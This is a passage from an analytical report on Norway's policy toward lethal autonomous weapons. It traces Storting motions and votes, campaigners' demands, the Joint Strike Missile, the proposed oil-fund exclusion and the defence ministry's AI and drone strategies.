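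By 2024 the government had done more on the issue, most notably by supporting a binding ban on certain autonomous weapons in its reply to the UN Secretary-General. The Socialist Left raised the matter again the following spring, when Fylkesnes, Lie and colleagues proposed putting peace work at the centre of Norwegian foreign policy in *Representantforslag 274 S (2024–2025)*. One of the motion's 17 points asked the government to work for "an international legally binding agreement that regulates autonomy in weapons" and secures meaningful human control. The party no longer asked for a ban or for Norwegian leadership, and it made no separate demand about companies that develop the technology. Its request was now much closer to the position the government was already taking in Geneva.

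Espen Barth Eide, Huitfeldt's successor as foreign minister, replied on 30 April 2025 in a letter attached to Stortinget's *Innst. 443 S (2024–2025)*. He wrote that in 2024 the government had advocated legally binding regulation under the two-tier approach. The government's primary aim was to establish "the legally binding instrument" within the CCW, whose members include all the most important military powers.

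Barth Eide's letter is firmer than the 2024 reply, in which Norway insisted on a binding form only for the ban. The letter presents both tiers as parts of one binding instrument. Either the government had hardened its position in the intervening year or the letter simplified it. The joint texts that Norway signed in the autumn of 2025 again omitted the words "legally binding". The government therefore made its clearest commitment to a comprehensive treaty to the Storting and used more flexible wording with foreign governments.

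The whole committee took note of the government's aim. Members from four parties still made the point a proposal of their own, so that the Storting could vote on it separately from the more controversial parts of the motion, such as joining the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. On 27 May the other members recommended rejecting the whole motion. The table compares the parties' positions in committee with their positions in 2021.

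| Party | 2021: lead the work for a treaty banning LAWS | 2025: work for a binding agreement on autonomy in weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Left | For | For |
| Red | Not on the committee | For |
| Liberals | Against (in government) | For |
| Christian Democrats | Against (in government) | For |
| Labour | Against | Against (in government) |
| Centre Party | Against | Against |
| Conservatives | Against (in government) | Against |
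| Progress Party | Against | Against |

An independent member, Christian Tybring-Gjedde, who had sat for the Progress Party in 2021, also joined the majority in 2025.

Only the Liberals and the Christian Democrats changed their position between the two votes. Both had since left government, which makes it easier to vote for requests that a minister must carry out. But the second text was also milder, and the two parties argued that artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons were shifting the moral boundaries of war and that Norway had to lead international disarmament. Labour and the Conservatives voted against both times, whether in government or in opposition.

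The debate on 5 June does not explain why Labour opposed a request that matched its own foreign minister's stated aim. According to Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2025), the debate on the whole motion lasted about 19 minutes, and none of the seven speakers mentioned autonomous weapons. Their reasons were general. Bengt Fasteraune said the Centre Party was reluctant to instruct the government in foreign policy, and that the government had more than met the intention behind most of the proposals. Søreide, who now chaired the committee, said the Conservatives disagreed with some points, that the government was already carrying out others, and that some were unsuitable as instructions. Trine Lise Sundnes said for Labour that the government largely supported the intentions but had to move carefully within the limits of realpolitik.

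Barth Eide said the only reason to vote against several good proposals was that the government had implemented them long ago or was already working on them. He did not list these proposals, and although his letter suggests he would have included the point on autonomous weapons, nobody in the chamber said so.

That is a good reason if the purpose of a resolution is to change policy, but a resolution can also hold a government to its policy, because ministers have to report to the Storting on how they follow up its requests. This one would have put on record that the agreement should be binding and that human control should be "meaningful". Three months later, Norway backed a joint statement in Geneva that called for neither in those words. A resolution would not have forbidden that, but the opposition could have asked the foreign minister to explain the difference.

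The minutes end before the vote, as they did in 2021. Ingrid Fiskaa of the Socialist Left told the chamber that none of her party's proposals would win a majority that day. The four parties recommending rejection had won 133 of the 169 seats in the 2021 election.

The Hurdal pledge was loosely worded, and by the end of 2025 the government had met its terms abroad. It had co-written proposals for what to ban and what to regulate, called for a binding ban and pressed for negotiations. It was slow to start, and took the clearest of these steps more than two years after making the pledge. The lack of a treaty hardly breaks the pledge, because the government did not promise one and Norway could not deliver one alone.

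There is less evidence of domestic action. Barth Eide's letter described only international work on autonomous weapons. It did not mention any rules for Norwegian companies that might develop them, although Støre and Huitfeldt had agreed in committee in 2021 that Norway must also regulate development "nationally".

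## Campaigners, the missile programme and the oil fund

### What campaigners asked for

When the Norwegian campaign against autonomous weapons began, Norway had no policy on them. On 4 September 2013, five days before the election that brought Erna Solberg to power, Norges Fredslag (the Norwegian Peace League) presented its case to more than 50 people at a breakfast seminar in Oslo. Its director, Alexander Harang, complained that parliament had never discussed fully autonomous weapons and that politicians had taken no position on a ban. Norwegian diplomats had also given no view when the UN Human Rights Council discussed the subject that May. Harang wanted Norway to state its views and commit to working for a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Norwegian campaign gets underway* (2013).

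Norway stated its first views eight months later, in Geneva. The campaign deserves only limited credit, because the CCW had since put the subject on its agenda and Norway would have needed a view anyway. The Storting was slower. Harang asked all the parties for a debate in spring 2014, but none took place. In 2017 every party on the Storting's foreign affairs committee called for Norwegian initiatives, though apparently few had worked out what these should be. The Peace League surveyed the parties in 2018, but a staff paper for Mellomkirkelig råd (2020), the Church of Norway's council for ecumenical and international relations, still found that they largely lacked a policy on the subject.

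In June 2019, 640 academics and technologists petitioned the government and the Storting to support negotiations on a binding instrument against the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons, and to lead that work. They also wanted Norway to declare that it would not develop or acquire such weapons. Morten Irgens, a vice-rector at the university OsloMet, had gathered the signatures. The signatories included more than 130 specialists in AI or robotics and the heads of several universities.

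Irgens told the university newspaper Khrono that he did not want to ban research on autonomy, which could, for example, help clear mines. He feared that autonomous weapons would become cheap enough for despots and terrorist groups. André Pettersen of Norway's defence research institute thought that armed forces would not want weapons they could not control, and that people would always program them and decide how to use them. Irgens accepted that a person decides to deploy the weapon, but objected that the weapon then determines when and how to use lethal force. In its reply to the petition, the foreign ministry favoured a political declaration, which fell well short of the binding instrument the signatories wanted.

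A committee of the Church of Norway wanted to go about as far as the academics. In a draft statement of March 2020, it called on Norway to lead the work for a preventive ban and to allow no development or production of autonomous weapons in the country. Most of its arguments were familiar from Geneva. A less familiar one was that the two sides have to be reconciled after a war, which the committee thought would be impossible if nobody could be held responsible for the harm. The staff paper also included counter-arguments, among them that death on a battlefield is seldom dignified and that machines might reduce suffering as well as people can, or better.

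The church council had already postponed the matter once, in November 2019, to get more background. In May 2022, Mellomkirkelig råd (2022) received a new draft whose title called for a ban. According to the case paper, the church's staff needed a statement to give them a political mandate, which suggests that the 2020 draft had not provided one. The paper also said that the statement had no clear audience and was not necessarily meant for publication at the time, so it is unlikely to have put much pressure on the government. In 2025, the UN's 80th anniversary year, Mellomkirkelig råd asked Norway to lead work on conventions that always hold human decision-makers responsible for the use of armed force, but it did not mention a ban on autonomous weapons.

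Researchers appealed more to Norway's interests. In *Norway's Policy on Emerging Military Technologies*, Stai and Martins (2021) summarised a webinar that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) co-hosted in June 2021, the same month the Storting debated the Socialist Left's first motion. They warned that the lack of effective regulation caused operational problems and increased security risks, but they also saw a chance for Norway to step up its arms control diplomacy. In a later report commissioned by the government, PRIO recommended a national advisory forum on the ethics of military AI. The Norwegian Red Cross focused on domestic law, and in 2022 Dyrud and colleagues gave the organisation draft provisions on autonomous weapons.

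It is hard to tell how much all this influenced the government. Campaigners asked for a binding treaty years before Norway called for a binding ban in 2024, so they could have influenced that decision. But by then most of the replies to the UN Secretary-General supported negotiating a binding instrument, and Norway had written its proposals with European allies. Its diplomats may have listened to Norwegian academics, to those allies, or to both. Petitions and public statements cannot show which, though the foreign ministry's internal papers might.

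### Was the Joint Strike Missile a "killer robot"?

In 2014 the campaign turned to a Norwegian weapon, the Joint Strike Missile, which Kongsberg was developing for Norway's new F-35 fighter jets. The government had decided to give Kongsberg another 2.2 billion kroner (about $330 million) for the work. The Local's *Norway's 'killer robot' technology under fire* described the missile as partially autonomous and able to "identify targets and make decisions to kill without human interference". Harang wanted a debate on the legal consequences before Kongsberg finished the missile.

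The missile is meant for ships and land targets. People choose the target and plan the route, and a pilot launches the missile. It then flies low and steers itself. In the last stretch, it uses an infrared seeker to check whether the object ahead is the chosen target and to select where to hit it. The crew can redirect the missile or call off the attack through a data link.

Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on how precisely people specify the target. If they assign it one particular ship, they have selected the target themselves, but if they send it to an area to hit any ship of a certain class, the missile selects among the ships it finds. Under the Geneva chair's capability test, a missile capable of the second kind of attack could fit the description agreed in 2026, even if its owner never used it that way.

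The missile would probably not have fitted Norway's definition of May 2014, which covered only weapons without meaningful human control. Pettersen gave a similar example in 2019: if an autonomous weapon attacks a warship on the open sea, people have clearly defined the target, even though the weapon itself decides to attack. The same weapon would be much riskier in a city centre. The label "killer robot" also suggests a machine that hunts people, which is a poor description of an anti-ship missile. Even the Red Cross proposal of 2026, which is stricter than Norway's, would permit warships as targets. Harang's call for rules before the technology advanced further was more convincing than his use of this missile as an example of what to ban.

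Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had suggested a moratorium on developing lethal robots until states agreed on new rules. Ine Eriksen Søreide, then defence minister, saw no purpose in one. When the Labour member Kåre Simensen asked what Norway should do if new weapons challenged international law, she answered that nobody had yet developed such technology. She accepted that more robots in war would raise complex questions, and said Norway followed the rules of the CCW.

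This was a weak argument against a moratorium on development, because a moratorium is most useful before the technology exists. It may have been a better argument for letting the missile programme continue, if the missile was under adequate human control. Søreide did not cite the money already committed or the jobs at Kongsberg, and nothing she said proves that they influenced her. Kongsberg said that it followed the authorities' rules and that it was not its task to assess questions of international law, which left those questions to the state's legal review of new weapons.

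### The proposal to exclude weapon makers from the oil fund

The oil fund invests abroad and is barred from owning companies that make certain weapons, so its exclusion list indicates which weapons Norway considers unacceptable. In April 2019 the government appointed a commission under Professor Ola Mestad to review the fund's ethical rules.

That December the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Input to the Committee to review the Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion* (2019) asked the commission to have the fund add fully autonomous weapons to its exclusion list. The campaign also wanted the fund to use meaningful human control as a test for weapons in general, because this would avoid technical definitions that soon go out of date. It wanted the exclusion to cover systems that select people as targets, even under meaningful human control, because it considered it dehumanising to kill people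 on the basis of data such as their weight or body heat. The campaign acknowledged that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. For the time being, it wanted the fund to monitor and talk to arms and technology companies that might develop them. If a company did not respond and the risk was high, the fund should put it under formal observation or exclude it.

The commission agreed with the first request. In *Verdier og ansvar* (Mestad, Andresen and colleagues, June 2020), it unanimously recommended that the fund exclude companies that make lethal autonomous weapons or components for them. It defined these as weapons for which the decision to use force is not under direct human control. The commission argued that responsibility for such weapons is unclear, that they could not distinguish civilians from fighters or respect a surrender, and that they might make states more willing to use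 force. It also thought it deeply problematic to leave a decision to kill to a machine.

Several of these arguments also appear in the campaign's submission, along with an appeal to the "public conscience", a standard from the law of war for cases that no treaty covers. This overlap is the best evidence that campaigners influenced an official Norwegian proposal, although the arguments were common by then and the commission could have found them elsewhere. ForUM (2020), a network of Norwegian organisations, and the Dutch peace group PAX both praised the recommendation. PAX hardly counts as independent of the campaign, because it had made the same two requests and the campaign's letter gave a PAX email address. The fund's Council on Ethics, which recommends exclusions, wanted the rules to be as clear as possible and thought the report helped (Etikkrådet's *Høring NOU 2020* (2020)).

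The word "direct" made the definition broad, because a crew does not directly control each shot of an automatic gun on a warship, and a pilot does not directly control the last seconds of a missile's flight. In its letter of 4 November, *Høring NOU 2020* (2020), the Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsdepartementet) declined to support the recommendation, mainly out of concern for Norway's own future weapons. It expected the armed forces to consider using this kind of technology in the coming years, and feared that people would take an exclusion to mean that Norway should not buy such weapons either. It also argued that automation could reduce human error and save the lives of civilians and soldiers. Norway had joined an American-led group of 13 countries working on the responsible military use of AI, and the ministry wanted to wait for the group's results.

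The ministry gave the arguments about industry less weight, calling them relevant but not decisive. Norwegian companies might want to make their technology more autonomous, and some already had weapon systems that relied on "artificial intelligence in target selection". The fund does not invest in Norway, so an exclusion could hurt these companies only indirectly, through their foreign partners. The ministry did not name the weapons, but its admission about target selection bears on Søreide's answer six years earlier.

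The ministry attached the opinion of the defence sector's ethics council, which found the category poorly defined. It could mean weapons without direct human control, which the council considered no different in principle from ordinary automatic weapons, for which somebody is always responsible. It could also mean weapons that make every decision themselves, but the council said that these did not exist and that nobody could know whether they would follow the law less well than people do. The council agreed that it would be very hard to accept a life-and-death decision that nobody could explain, but thought this argument would also count against civilian technology, for example in health care. That comparison is rather loose, because a medical system is meant to help the patient, who can normally refuse the treatment.

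The objections from the ministry and its ethics council are hard to reconcile. An exclusion would hurt Norwegian companies' partners only if the definition were wide enough to cover weapons already in production. A narrow definition would cover only weapons that do not exist, so an exclusion would not harm those companies for now. The commission could have answered much of the criticism by choosing the narrow definition and explaining it, though the fund would then have had no companies to exclude for some time.

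The Storting did not adopt the proposal in 2021. The majority of its finance committee objected that there was no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and the minority replied that the fund had excluded makers of cluster munitions before any treaty banned them. That precedent shows that the fund does not have to wait for a treaty, but it only partly answers the majority, because cluster munitions were an existing product that investors could identify, whereas a weapon's autonomy may depend on its software. States have had an agreed working description since September 2026, which weakens the majority's objection. But the description is so broad that the fund might have to exclude many ordinary makers of air defences if it applied the wording unchanged.

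The debate about the fund has since turned to whether its weapon rules are too strict. In November 2025, when the Council on Ethics' work was paused, the government appointed a committee to review the whole framework, according to Regjeringen.no's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). In its report of 15 October 2026, the committee proposed letting the fund invest in Western companies that make nuclear weapons, according to Wergeland and Lydersen's *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (2026). The 2020 commission, by contrast, had wanted to extend the nuclear exclusion to platforms built only to deliver such weapons. The new proposal drew furious criticism, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Jens Stoltenberg, now finance minister, has told the trade union confederation LO to expect an updated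 framework from 2027. If the government follows the committee on nuclear weapons, it seems unlikely to add autonomous weapons, which no treaty prohibits, to the fund's exclusions.

### Autonomy in Norway's own armed forces

In 2020 the Ministry of Defence asked for time to see how technology and ethics would develop. By 2023 it wanted more autonomy in Norwegian weapons. The ministry's *Strategi for kunstig intelligens for forsvarssektoren*, which nordics.info's *Military Artificial Intelligence in Norway* (2024) dates to October 2023, says that using AI to develop weapons' autonomous properties will be "very important" for the defence sector. It cites Norway's large territory and small population, and the need to counter opponents who will have such weapons.

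The AI strategy also calls meaningful human control very important, both for complying with the law and for ensuring ethical use. But it says the degree of control needed depends on a system's design and purpose, and that some systems using AI will have no operator. It repeats Søreide's 2018 principle on unlawful weapons and adds that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. On the Hurdal platform's pledge, it promises to help develop international norms "in close cooperation with close allies". The pledge sounds more cautious here than it did in 2021, and Norway's working paper with six NATO members the following spring fits that description.

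The strategy was a partial step towards domestic regulation. The ministry promised to ensure that AI in the defence sector follows five principles, based partly on NATO's, which cover lawfulness, human responsibility, explainability, reliability and governance. Operators must be trained to notice when a system behaves abnormally, and the system must allow them to act when it does. The ministry also considered it important that the arms industry follow the principles. However, the strategy is not a law and sets no penalty for companies that ignore them.

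The Norwegian Ministry of Defence's 2025 *Drone Strategy for the Defence Sector* puts more emphasis on speed and lists autonomy software among the technologies the government wants to prioritise. Drones with more autonomy can keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, a few operators can control many of them, and they can carry out coordinated attacks over long distances. Each of these advantages makes it harder for a person to approve every attack, and jamming may also prevent anyone from calling one off.

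The drone strategy says that people must keep a central role, but that the division of tasks between people and machines should depend on the context, the threat and operational needs. Its passages on autonomy and international law do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". They are closer to the "context-appropriate" control in the joint texts that Norway signed at the UN talks that autumn. The strategy does say that a human being will always be responsible for decisions. This is a weaker guarantee than a requirement for meaningful human control, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having had much control over it.

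The strategy also warns that autonomy and AI can make Article 36 reviews difficult, and that legal uncertainty could slow development more than the government would like. The government therefore wants to identify legal problems as early as possible and help start-ups and smaller companies prepare for the requirements. This is sensible, since changing a design costs less than changing a finished weapon. But none of the measures listed under regulation would limit how much autonomy a Norwegian company may build into a weapon, a limit the academics had asked for in 2019 and the Socialist Left in 2021.
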